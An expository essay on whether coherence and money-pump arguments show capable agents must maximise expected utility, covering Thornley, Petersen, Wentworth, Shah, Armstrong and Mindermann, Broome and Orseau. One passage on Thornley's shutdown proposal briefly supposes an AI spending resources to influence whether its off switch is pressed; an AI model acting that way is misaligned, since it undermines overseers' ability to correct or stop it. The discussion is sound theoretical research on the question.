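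The cautious agent shows that it is possible to maximise a number without maximising expected utility. It gives every gamble a real number and always takes the gamble with the highest, so its preferences are complete and transitive. But they violate independence, so no assignment of utilities to the three prizes produces expected utilities that match its ranking of the gambles.

A more everyday case is a goal with a limit attached. Bowling and colleagues show that an agent which maximises one quantity subject to a constraint on the average of another can violate both independence and continuity. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as it can while keeping its average delay to at most 10 minutes. Plan X earns $5 per trip with an average delay of 10 minutes, and plan Y earns $10 with a delay of 15. The company prefers X because Y breaks the limit. Now suppose it must use plan Z, which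 earns $2 with a delay of 5 minutes, on a randomly chosen half of its trips, and can use either X or Y on the rest. Mixing X with Z earns an average of $3.50 per trip with an average delay of 7.5 minutes. Mixing Y with Z earns $6 with an average delay of exactly 10, so the company prefers this mixture. The company also maximises a number, which is its average earnings if the plan keeps to the limit and −1 if it doesn't. But it has to calculate that number for the plan as a whole and can't do so by scoring each trip and taking the average.

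## Arguments that agents without a single score do worse

The taxi company and the cautious gambler both violate independence, and neither seems worse off for it. According to a popular argument, such agents are bound to do worse in some situation.

1. If an agent's preferences don't fit the maximisation of expected utility, then in some situations it follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would never have left it worse off and would sometimes have left it better off.
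2. Sufficiently capable agents don't follow dominated strategies.
3. So the preferences of sufficiently capable agents fit the maximisation of expected utility.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed a version of this argument in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, developed it. Both hoped to predict something about future machines without knowing the machines' goals.

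Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives the example of Alice, who has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than she started with. Her trades imply inconsistent prices, because the first makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and the second only if it is worth at most 2. Yudkowsky argues that whenever no set of prices explains an agent's trades, some rearrangement of the trades would have left the agent with more of some fruit and no less of any other.

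The same reasoning applies to things people refuse to price. Suppose a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he pays $1 million for one child's liver transplant and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by moving the money. To avoid such mistakes, he must act as if a life had a consistent dollar value, at least when each option is small compared with his budget. But he needn't have a value in mind. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every one that costs more than $600,000, his choices fit both a price of $510,000 and a price of $590,000.

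### Paying to go round in a circle

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it started with. The simplest one exploits cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple.

| Trade | Why the agent accepts | Total paid |
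|---|---|---|
| Apple and a cent for a cherry | Prefers cherries to apples | 1 cent |
| Cherry and a cent for a banana | Prefers bananas to cherries | 2 cents |
| Banana and a cent for an apple | Prefers apples to bananas | 3 cents |

The agent has an apple again but is three cents poorer. Refusing every trade would have left it with an apple and all its money, so its strategy was dominated. The trader can also offer the same trades again.

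This pump relies on the agent judging each offer without considering later ones. An agent that knew about all three offers could work backwards from the last. It would realise that if it accepted the banana, it would then buy the apple, so the second offer is really a choice between keeping the cherry and ending up with an apple. It prefers the cherry, so it would stop there, having paid one cent for a fruit it prefers to the one it started with. But foresight doesn't defeat every pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives pumps against agents that know every offer in advance.

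The AI researcher John Wentworth reaches a related conclusion with an example that involves no payments. In Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, an agent always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. No scores for the food it ends up with can make every swap an improvement. Only equal scores are consistent with the swaps, and they don't explain why the agent always swaps in the same direction. Wentworth limits this conclusion to scores for final outcomes, because a score for the whole sequence of events could fit any behaviour.

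### The cautious gambler and the careful traveller

An agent without cyclic preferences may still violate independence, and there is a money pump for this too. The cautious agent with r(p) = p², for example, violates independence. It scores $1 million at 1 and $5 million at 1.5, and prefers Allais's option A to option B.

Suppose the draw happens in two stages. An official first announces whether the winning ticket is between 1 and 89. If it is, the agent gets $1 million. If it isn't, the agent chooses between a certain $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Planning to take the million amounts to option A, and planning to gamble amounts to option B, so before the announcement the agent prefers the plan of taking the million, by 1 to 0.9851. But if it learns that the ticket is above 89, it will gamble, because the gamble is then worth (10/11)²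 × 1.5, or about 1.24, while the certain million is still worth only 1.

An agent that foresees its change of mind will pay a small fee in advance to remove the later choice. It then gets $1 million minus the fee, although it could have had the full $1 million by declining the gamble. An expected utility maximiser never pays such a fee, because tickets 1 to 89 add the same amount to both plans and so can't affect its preference between them. The cautious agent could also avoid the fee if it could stick to a plan it would later want to abandon.

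There is no known money pump for continuity. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes the closest case. The traveller who puts safety before money will pay a cent to avoid a 10 per cent risk of injury, another to avoid a 1 per cent risk, and another to avoid a risk of one in a trillion. Each cent buys something she values more than the cent, so she suffers no guaranteed loss, though her behaviour may look foolish. Bales adds that an AI might be designed to behave like this, for example if it treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

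### What the theorems cover

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a more basic objection in 2023. Defenders of the argument often cite "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent must maximise expected utility or else follow dominated strategies. Thornley checked these theorems and concluded that none of them proves this.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem don't involve trades, losses or dominated strategies, so neither gives an agent that breaks the axioms a reason to follow them.

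Other results do concern losses, but they restrict beliefs. Suppose someone gives heads a probability of 60 per cent and tails 70 per cent. She would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and 70 cents for one that pays $1 on tails. Together the tickets cost $1.30 and always pay $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) gives Bruno de Finetti's theorem that an agent is safe from Dutch books if and only if its probabilities are consistent. But an agent with consistent probabilities may still have no preference between law and the clarinet.

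The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the argument. It shows that any undominated policy for acting on observations maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. However, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Some critics replied that every theorem has assumptions, and that nobody lists them all when explaining it in plain English. But completeness is too important to leave out, because even Gustafsson's money pumps against violations of the other axioms assume it. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether incomplete preferences lead to losses.

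### A pump for incomplete preferences

Let A be the law job with the $500 raise, B the clarinet job, and A− the law job without the raise. The would-be lawyer prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either law job. Suppose she starts with A. If someone offers to swap it for B, she may accept, since she has no preference between them. If she is then offered A− in exchange for B, she may accept again, and she would end up in the law job she started with, earning $500 a year less.

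In the fruit example, the agent's preferences required it to accept every trade. The would-be lawyer's preferences allow both swaps but don't require either, and refusing either one would prevent the loss. Thornley suggests that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up A for B, this rule forbids A−, so she keeps the clarinet job.

The rule requires memory. When someone who holds B is offered A−, she can't decide whether to accept from the offer alone. She must refuse if she has previously turned down A, but is free to accept if she has never had A. She doesn't need to remember every option she has turned down, though. If she has turned down both A and A−, she can forget A−, because anything worse than A− is also worse than A.

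It also requires foresight. Suppose she gives up A for a trial with an orchestra. The orchestra then closes, leaving her only A− and unemployment. Both are worse than A, so the rule forbids them both. She would never have joined the trial if she had known this would happen. Thornley therefore assumes that the agent knows in advance which choices it will face, can work backwards from the last one, and has transitive preferences. Under these assumptions, the agent gives up an option only if at least one of the later possibilities isn't worse.

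The rule also never makes such an agent act against its preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down X, and the rule now forbids Y, because Y is worse than X, but allows Z. If the agent preferred Y to Z, then by transitivity Z would also be worse than X, and the rule would have forbidden Z too. So the agent can't prefer Y to Z.

An agent that doesn't know which options are coming may still lose out, but so may an agent with complete preferences. Someone who accepts a job on Monday and gets a better offer on Tuesday has been unlucky, whether or not she can rank every career.

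Bales isn't convinced that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid the money pump. He wants to predict behaviour and treats preferences as dispositions to choose. He suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for that purpose, though he doesn't defend this in detail.

### Does the rule complete the preferences?

Thornley's rule concerns options that the agent has already turned down, but an agent can also lose by choosing too early. Suppose the would-be lawyer can sign for A− today, or wait until tomorrow and choose between A and B. If she signs today, she misses a raise that she could have had just by waiting. The rule doesn't prevent this, because she hasn't turned anything down yet. To avoid the loss, she needs to compare whole plans.

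Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule for doing this. At each point, the agent keeps the plans still open to it that it finds acceptable, but discards any that was worse than another plan open to it earlier. Petersen proves that an agent that applies this rule by working backwards from its final choices never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen. The proof doesn't assume full transitivity, only that there are no cycles containing a definite preference. Petersen also shows that a similar rule that ignores earlier alternatives can fail.

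Wentworth and David Lorell had argued that incomplete preferences do cause losses. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, model an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Two friends, John and David, share a pizza, with these utilities:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and then anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David would veto the second, so they keep the mushroom pizza, although both prefer pepperoni. If each agrees in advance to give up one veto, they get pepperoni and both gain a point. They would then act on a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last.

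This agreement could leave one of the friends worse off if one kind of swap comes up more often than the other. Wentworth and Lorell therefore make each concession take effect with a certain probability, chosen so that the friends eat anchovy as often as before and pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom. This is better on average, but if only John's concession takes effect, he may swap a mushroom pizza for anchovy and be stuck with it. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that the friends plan ahead when making the agreement but not when trading, and that the friends must agree about which offers are likely.

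Petersen answers that the loss comes from how the committee chooses. It considers only the next swap and keeps what it has unless every member prefers the alternative. A committee that looked two swaps ahead would see that swapping to mushroom lets it then swap to pepperoni, which both members prefer, and would accept both swaps without changing anyone's preferences.

Wentworth replied that Petersen's rule completes the agent's preferences anyway, only sooner. The agent picks a plan at the start, and from then on it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour the plan. Petersen compares this with a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule has set off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice of direction was arbitrary, and it might go to the water next time.

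The small-improvement argument applies here too. If we model the would-be lawyer as indifferent between A and B, we must predict that she will always choose a slightly better clarinet job over A. But she might choose A. So a complete ranking can describe what she does on one occasion, as Wentworth says, but it gives the wrong prediction when the options change.

Unforeseen options can fill some of the gaps in the agent's preferences, because its earlier refusals restrict its later choices. But Petersen proves that some gaps can remain. Suppose the options fall into groups, such as law jobs and music jobs, and the agent can rank any two options in the same group but no two in different groups. Then, however many choices the agent faces, there is still at least one option in each group that it can choose or pass over arbitrarily.

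The dispute matters for Thornley's proposal for AI systems that accept being shut down. If a system has no preference between futures in which someone presses its off switch and futures in which nobody does, it might not spend resources influencing which happens. Wentworth worries that a system following Petersen's rule would pick one kind of future at the start and then work to bring it about. Petersen agrees that the rule alone doesn't prevent this, but points out that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions meant to do so.

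### Would a capable agent bother?

Even if every violation of the axioms exposed an agent to a money pump, a capable agent might not remove all of its violations. Bales argues that the benefits of removing them are smaller than they seem. To operate a pump, a trader has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right goods to offer, and the agent loses nothing if nobody does this. Chance events can sometimes cause the same losses, but this gives the agent a reason to fix only the violations that are likely to lead to them. Obeying the axioms also doesn't protect an agent from fraud, threats or a better-informed investor, which are much more common ways of losing money.

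Making preferences consistent also takes effort that could go into understanding the stock market instead. Maximising expected utility exactly can take too much computing power, though an approximation may be feasible.

A less obvious problem arises when an AI helps to design its successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and makes its successor's preferences consistent by having it prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, even though the original AI prefers C.

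Bales also points to company boards. Suppose Alice ranks three projects Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The board's preferences are cyclic even though no member's are, yet companies in highly competitive industries decide by majority vote. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a board that votes on each question once and doesn't reopen it won't cycle through the projects. Its procedure protects it in much the same way as Thornley's rule protects the would-be lawyer.

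Bales concludes that the argument fails as it stands, but he thinks a weaker version may survive. Competition and design effort may push AI systems towards avoiding the money pumps they are most likely to encounter, so that expected utility theory approximately describes their behaviour in common situations.

### Several values and one weighted sum

A separate argument starts from the agent's values instead of its trades. Suppose it has several, such as its own welfare, its family's welfare and the survival of civilisation, and wants more of each when the others aren't affected. *A fungibility theorem*, which credits the result to Stuart Armstrong, gives conditions under which such an agent should maximise a single weighted sum of these values.

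Each value assigns every policy a number, which is the average amount of that value the policy would produce. Write V₁(p), …, Vₙ(p) for the numbers that policy p gets. The theorem assumes that the agent can mix policies. For any policies p and q and any probability t, there must be a policy that scores t·Vᵢ(p) + (1−t)·Vᵢ(q) on every value i. The agent can achieve this by picking p with probability t and q otherwise, and then following whichever it picked. The theorem then states that if p is undominated, meaning that no policy does better on one value without doing worse on another, there are weights c₁, …, cₙ, none negative and not all zero, such that p maximises

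c₁·V₁ + … + cₙ·Vₙ.

Suppose an agent has two values and can choose among three policies worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None of the three dominates another, but no weighting ranks (4, 4) first. With weights c₁ and c₂, its weighted sum is 4c₁ + 4c₂, while the better of the other two is worth at least 5c₁ + 5c₂. This is because a coin flip between the other two averages (5, 5). An agent that chose (4, 4) would therefore get less of both values than the coin flip would give it on average.

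If we plot every available policy and mixture on a graph, with one value on each axis, they fill a shape without dents. An undominated policy lies on the upper right edge of the shape, and we can draw a straight line through it with the whole shape on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights. If the agent couldn't mix policies, (4, 4) would sit in a dent in the edge, and there might be no such line through it.

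The result assumes that the agent can put a number on each value, list all its values, and commit to a policy for the rest of its life. It also assumes that the agent judges a gamble on each value by the average, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The coin flip averages (5, 5), but it always yields either (10, 0) or (0, 10), which leaves one of the values with nothing. Someone who wants to be sure of some of each might reasonably choose the policy worth (4, 4), and the theorem gives her no reason to switch unless she already cares only about averages.

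The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. If we replace (4, 4) with (6, 6), the new policy is best whenever neither weight is more than one and a half times the other. Outside that range, (10, 0) or (0, 10) is best. All three policies are undominated, and the theorem gives no reason to choose one over another.

The weights that fit an agent's choices may also change with its options, as commenters on the theorem pointed out. Suppose an agent always maximises the smaller of its two values. From the mixtures of (10, 0) and (0, 10), it chooses (5, 5), which maximises the weighted sum only if the weights are equal. From the mixtures of (20, 0) and (0, 10), it chooses about (6.7, 6.7), which maximises the weighted sum only if the second value has twice the weight of the first. Both choices are undominated, but no single pair of weights fits both.

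Such an agent does lose something if it can plan for both menus in advance. If each is equally likely, its rule averages about 5.8 on each value. It could instead choose (0, 10) from the first menu and (14, 3) from the second, for an average of (7, 6.5). The same weights fit both choices, with the second value counting double. But the calculation depends on how likely the agent thinks each menu is. *A fungibility theorem* acknowledges that a policy that is undominated according to the agent's beliefs today may have been dominated according to its beliefs yesterday, and the theorem doesn't determine which beliefs to use.

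### Dominated acts under Savage's axioms

Wakker (1993) showed in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance* that an agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still be willing to exchange one act for another that is certain to turn out worse. Expected utility therefore doesn't always give the protection against dominated choices that the original argument attributes to it.

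If a machine will draw a whole number and an agent considers every number equally likely, no number can have a positive probability, because enough of them would then add up to more than 1. So each number has probability zero, although one is certain to come up. Standard probability theory rules this out by requiring the probabilities of separate events to add up even when there are infinitely many events. Savage's axioms guarantee this only for finitely many events.

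The agent is now offered a free ticket that pays $1 if the number is 1, half a dollar if it is 2, a third of a dollar if it is 3, and so on. The ticket always pays something, so it is better than no ticket in every state. But the probability that the number is 1,000 or less is zero, so the agent is certain that the ticket will pay less than a tenth of a cent. The same reasoning applies to every larger number, so the ticket's expected utility is equal to that of no ticket, and the agent is indifferent between them.

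According to *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026), joint work with Jingni Yang, this problem affects every agent that satisfies Savage's axioms in their original setting, where every set of states counts as an event and the agent has preferences over every possible act. Any such agent is indifferent between some act and another that is at least as good in every state and strictly better throughout an event that matters to its preferences. The proof needs no further assumptions if the states can be written in an infinite list. For larger infinite sets of states, it uses the axiom of constructibility, an assumption about sets that standard mathematics neither proves nor refutes.

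Wakker took the result to mean that a bookmaker could exploit the agent. The 2026 work makes a weaker claim, because the agent is merely indifferent, and whether anyone can profit from this depends on further assumptions about how it trades. In the ticket example, the agent might give the ticket away, but it wouldn't pay a cent to get rid of it.

*Savage Without Monotonicity* lists five ways to block the construction: requiring probabilities to add up over infinite lists of events, adding dominance as a separate axiom, restricting the acts, restricting the outcomes, or restricting the states. Wakker proved that the problem can't arise for acts with finitely many possible outcomes. If the smallest payment is one cent, for example, the ticket pays nothing when the number is above 100, so it is no longer better than nothing in every state.

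## Why any behaviour maximises some function

Agents with cyclic, cautious or incomplete preferences all break an axiom of expected utility, yet each of them maximises some function. We only have to let the score depend on everything the agent does, instead of on what it ends up with. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe that works for any policy. If h is a history and a is an action, let

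U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise,

and add up these points over all the steps. An agent that follows the policy gets a point at every step. No agent can get more than one point per step, so no other behaviour scores higher.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it runs for three steps, and at each step it can twitch or keep still. There are eight possible sequences, and each earns one point per twitch.

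| Behaviour | Number of sequences | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Three twitches | 1 | 3 |
| Two twitches | 3 | 2 |
| One twitch | 3 | 1 |
| No twitches | 1 | 0 |

The robot twitches three times, so it maximises U. The same construction works for an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A", and for one that follows a long list of randomly generated actions.

The recipe needs a small change if the agent can affect how long it runs. Suppose the robot could spend its first step plugging itself in, which would let it run for five more steps. It would lose the first point but could then earn five, more than the three it would get by twitching from the start, so twitching from the start would no longer maximise U. An endless run is also a problem, because an infinite total is still infinite after losing one point. Both problems disappear if an action earns a point only when it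 and every earlier action match the policy. A robot that starts by plugging itself in then earns nothing, and one that first deviates at the tenth step of an endless run earns only nine points.

An even simpler function gives every history the same score, so every behaviour maximises it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points out that describing something as maximising a constant function makes no false predictions, but no informative ones either. We can write down such a function without knowing anything about the agent. Shah's function does single out one behaviour, but we have to know the agent's whole policy before we can write the function down.

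So any system's behaviour fits some function. Shah concludes that this fact can't show that an agent is goal-directed, meaning that it acts to bring about certain outcomes across varied circumstances. This conclusion matters for arguments that infer dangerous goals from an AI's intelligence alone. It also limits what money pumps can show, since it is hard to say what it would mean to exploit the twitching robot.

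### Why the theorem still has content

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that some preferences have no utility function, while Shah's recipe gives one for any behaviour. These results are compatible because the theorem starts from a fixed set of outcomes, and its axioms require an agent's preferences to be consistent across comparisons involving those outcomes.

No scores fit the agent that pays to swap fruits in a circle if the outcomes are fruits. But if the outcomes are histories, "kept the apple" and "made three swaps and got the apple back" are different outcomes, and the second can have a higher score. Every history is different, so the agent never returns to an earlier outcome. Shah notes that in a world without chance, the axioms then require only a transitive ranking of histories. We can always construct such a ranking by putting the history the agent chose above the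 ones it didn't.

The recipe also concerns behaviour, and a preference relation covers much more than behaviour. The taxi company that limits its average delay ranks plans in a way that violates independence, even if we describe each plan as a lottery over complete histories of its trips. But whichever plan the company adopts is a policy, and that policy gets the maximum score under a function of Shah's kind. The company's behaviour therefore fits a utility function even though its preferences break the axioms. The recipe also doesn't show that an agent computes a score, since the robot may twitch because of a loose wire.

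### The last apple and the refused million

Treating whole histories as outcomes is an extreme form of redescription, which means adding detail to the outcomes until choices that broke an axiom no longer do. In most cases a little detail is enough. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, imagines a dinner guest who takes nothing when there is one apple left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. If the outcomes are just "an apple" and "nothing", "nothing" must score higher to fit her first choice, and "an apple" must score higher to fit her second. She leaves the last apple out of politeness. If we give 0 to taking the last apple, 1 to taking nothing, and 2 to taking an apple and leaving another, the scores fit both choices.

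Sen argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. This is a more radical conclusion than that the guest was consistent all along. A muddled guest could take the same fruit as a polite one, and an observer who knows only what was in the basket and what she took can't tell which she is.

Redescribing the outcomes can also make the Allais choices consistent with maximising expected utility. If nothing, $1 million and $5 million again have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5, option B has an expected utility of 1.04, and option A, the sure million, has 1. But perhaps getting nothing is much worse for the chooser if she could have had a sure million. We can treat "nothing, after refusing a sure million" as a separate outcome with a utility of −5. Only option B can lead to it, with a probability of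 1 per cent, so B's expected utility falls to 0.99 and A becomes the better choice. Options C and D are unaffected, and D is still better than C. Choosing A and D, as many people do, therefore maximises her expected utility both times.

This explanation works only if she would feel strong regret. With these utilities, the regretted outcome must score below −4, so the regret must be more than four times as bad as winning a million is good. If $5 million were worth only 1.2, any score below −1 would be enough. Some people may feel that much regret, but regret can't explain why someone who expects not to mind losing would choose A and D.

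### Which differences count

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome asked of such redescriptions, "Where will it all end?" Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs his argument. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. This is a cycle, but Maurice has an explanation. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, and staying at home when he could have gone to Rome wouldn't. If we distinguish these two ways of staying at home, we can rank his options without a cycle:

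1. Home, when the alternative was Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, when the alternative was mountaineering

But the same method also works for people who have no explanation for their choices. The fruit-swapper's cycle disappears if we treat "an apple instead of a banana" and "an apple instead of a cherry" as different outcomes. In general, if we label every option with whatever it was offered against, no outcome appears in two different comparisons, so transitivity can't fail. Broome calls this the emptiness problem. If no choices could violate the axiom, it gives no guidance about what to choose.

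His remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we could split outcomes as finely as we like, but require the agent to be indifferent between them unless such a difference exists. Either way, Maurice's choices form a cycle again if fear of looking cowardly isn't a good reason for a preference. We can still explain the dinner guest's choices by splitting outcomes, because it is reasonable to care about good manners, but not the fruit-swapper's, since an apple is no nicer when the alternative was a cherry. For the Allais choices, the dispute becomes whether it is rational to mind a loss more after refusing a sure gain.

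The rule therefore needs a standard for what it is rational to care about, and consistency alone can't provide one. Broome used this point against moderate Humeanism, the view that any preferences are rationally acceptable if they are consistent with each other. A moderate Humean can't call it irrational to care whether the alternative to an apple was a banana or a cherry. But Broome argues that if she allows this preference, her demand for consistency no longer rules out any pattern of choices.

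Mamou disagrees, arguing that decision theory starts from a description of the choice that already includes everything relevant to the agent, and doesn't determine whether that description is legitimate. He thinks this requires a separate theory, which a Humean could accept. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, also criticises using redescription to protect the axioms from counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a more relaxed response, which is to accept that redescription can make any preferences fit the axioms. On this view, expected utility theory is a way of organising what we know about someone's beliefs and desires, rather than a standard she could fail to meet. That seems a reasonable use of the theory, but we then can't also use it to show that agents ought to have utility functions.

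### Choices that nobody could be offered

To save moderate Humeanism, Dreier proposed asking Maurice whether he also prefers staying at home, when the alternative is Rome, to mountaineering. If he does, he really distinguishes between the two ways of staying at home, and his preferences are rational. If he failed to notice the cycle, or noticed it and didn't care, they are irrational. This test doesn't require anyone to judge whether his fear of looking cowardly is reasonable.

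However, nobody could offer Maurice that choice. If he is choosing between home and mountaineering, the alternative to staying at home isn't Rome. Fine splitting produces many such comparisons. With three destinations, each offered against either of the others, there are six outcomes and 15 pairs of outcomes, but only three of these pairs could be on offer. With ten destinations there are 90 outcomes and 4,005 pairs, of which 45 could be on offer. Completeness applies to every pair, but for most of them a preference can't be a disposition to choose, because the choice could never arise.

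Mamou objects that Dreier's test also gives wrong answers. Suppose Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home, so she chooses home over Rome. Her unusual attitude concerns Rome, and she may well prefer mountaineering to staying at home whatever the alternative was. If so, she fails the test that Maurice passes, though her preferences seem just as sensible. Dreier could reply by testing all the redescribed options, but Maurice and Mauricette would then have to consider a long list of impossible choices before they could defend an ordinary one.

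Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory partly avoids this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agent in Jeffrey's theory ranks only propositions that he considers possible. "Maurice turns down Rome and stays at home" and "Maurice goes mountaineering" are both possible, so Maurice can prefer one of them to be true even though he could never choose between them. However, the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved, determines much less than Savage's does. The same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two events is more likely.

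### One behaviour, many goals

Even with the outcomes fixed, we can't infer an agent's goal from its behaviour without assuming something about how well the agent pursues it. A café customer who always orders tea may like tea best and choose what she likes, but she would place the same orders if she liked tea least and chose what she disliked, or if she had no preferences and ordered out of habit.

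Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make this precise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* by splitting an agent into a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each state, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out both parts. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function it is given.

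The three explanations of the tea order correspond to three pairs that fit every policy:

- The reward is 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This is Shah's function again.
- The reward is the negative of that one, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- The reward is always 0, and the planner produces the policy whatever the reward.

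Further observation can't distinguish these pairs, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state. This makes the problem worse than two ambiguities that researchers had already described. One is the harmless choice of scale and zero point. The other is that several goals may lead to the same behaviour in one environment, but an observer can often tell them apart by watching the agent in others.

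Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Given any pair that fits, a program can compute the policy and build any of the three pairs above in a few extra lines. So each of the three is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Simplicity can't separate a goal from its opposite either. If we reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner reverse it back, the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer.

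The pair we would consider the true description of a person is probably much longer, because it has to record her biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good description of these people would have to include that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the true pair is longer, and they state this as a conjecture. Their results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since the true pair could have the shortest program in a contrived one. But it would be odd to rely on a contrived language, because choosing the right one would require already knowing the true pair.

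Someone trying to help the agent could do badly if they guessed wrong. If nothing is known about the planner, then whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which the loss is at least half the largest possible. In practice, people regularly guess each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. One such assumption is that the café customer is roughly competent at getting what she wants, which rules out the theory that she hates tea.

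### Restricting what the score can depend on

The claim that an agent maximises a utility function can be informative again if we restrict the functions allowed. The most direct way is to decide in advance what the score may depend on, such as only the final state of the world. Suppose each twitch returns the robot's arm to its starting position, and the score can depend only on where the arm finishes. Keeping still also leaves the arm there, so all eight sequences get the same score, and the score can't explain why the robot twitches. The same problem arises with the fruit-swapper if its score can depend only on which fruit it holds.

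The constant function satisfies this restriction too, so we must also require that the agent could have done something with a lower score. An agent then fails the test if its behaviour fits only functions that score all its options equally. This excludes both the twitching robot and the fruit-swapper.

Scoring only snapshots can also exclude agents that clearly have goals. A climber may want to reach a summit on foot, but a snapshot of her at the top might look the same if she had arrived by helicopter. Shah points out that functions of snapshots can't capture everything people care about, and that we have no reason to assume an AI's utility function would take this form. We could let the score depend on the route as well, but each addition makes it easier to fit behaviour that has no goal.

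### Penalising complicated descriptions

Another approach is to allow many functions but ask whether they describe the behaviour better than a simple rule would. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished between predicting a thing's behaviour from its physical workings and predicting it by treating the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this distinction into a calculation. They call something a device if it is best described by how it responds to inputs, and an agent if it is best described by what it optimises.

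Some of Dennett's examples illustrate the difference. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". The neural network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. So a system can count as an agent on this test even if it only reacts to the current board position.

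Orseau and colleagues' experiments use a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device description is a table that gives the next move for each combination of the last move and what is in front of the triangle. There are 24 combinations and four moves, so there are more than 100 trillion possible tables. In the agent description, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some chance of a mistake at each step. Orseau and colleagues start with equal odds on the two kinds of description, then use Bayes' rule to update the odds according to how well each kind predicts the moves. Each kind's prediction is an average over all its tables or goals. A kind of description that could fit almost any behaviour gives each one little probability, so it gains little from fitting the observed moves.

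| Behaviour | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | More than 10 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 900 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

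The trip to the blue balloon, though clumsy, is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and the trip was longer. Orseau and colleagues also tested a triangle that headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. Their method classified it as an agent only when they allowed for occasional changes of goal.

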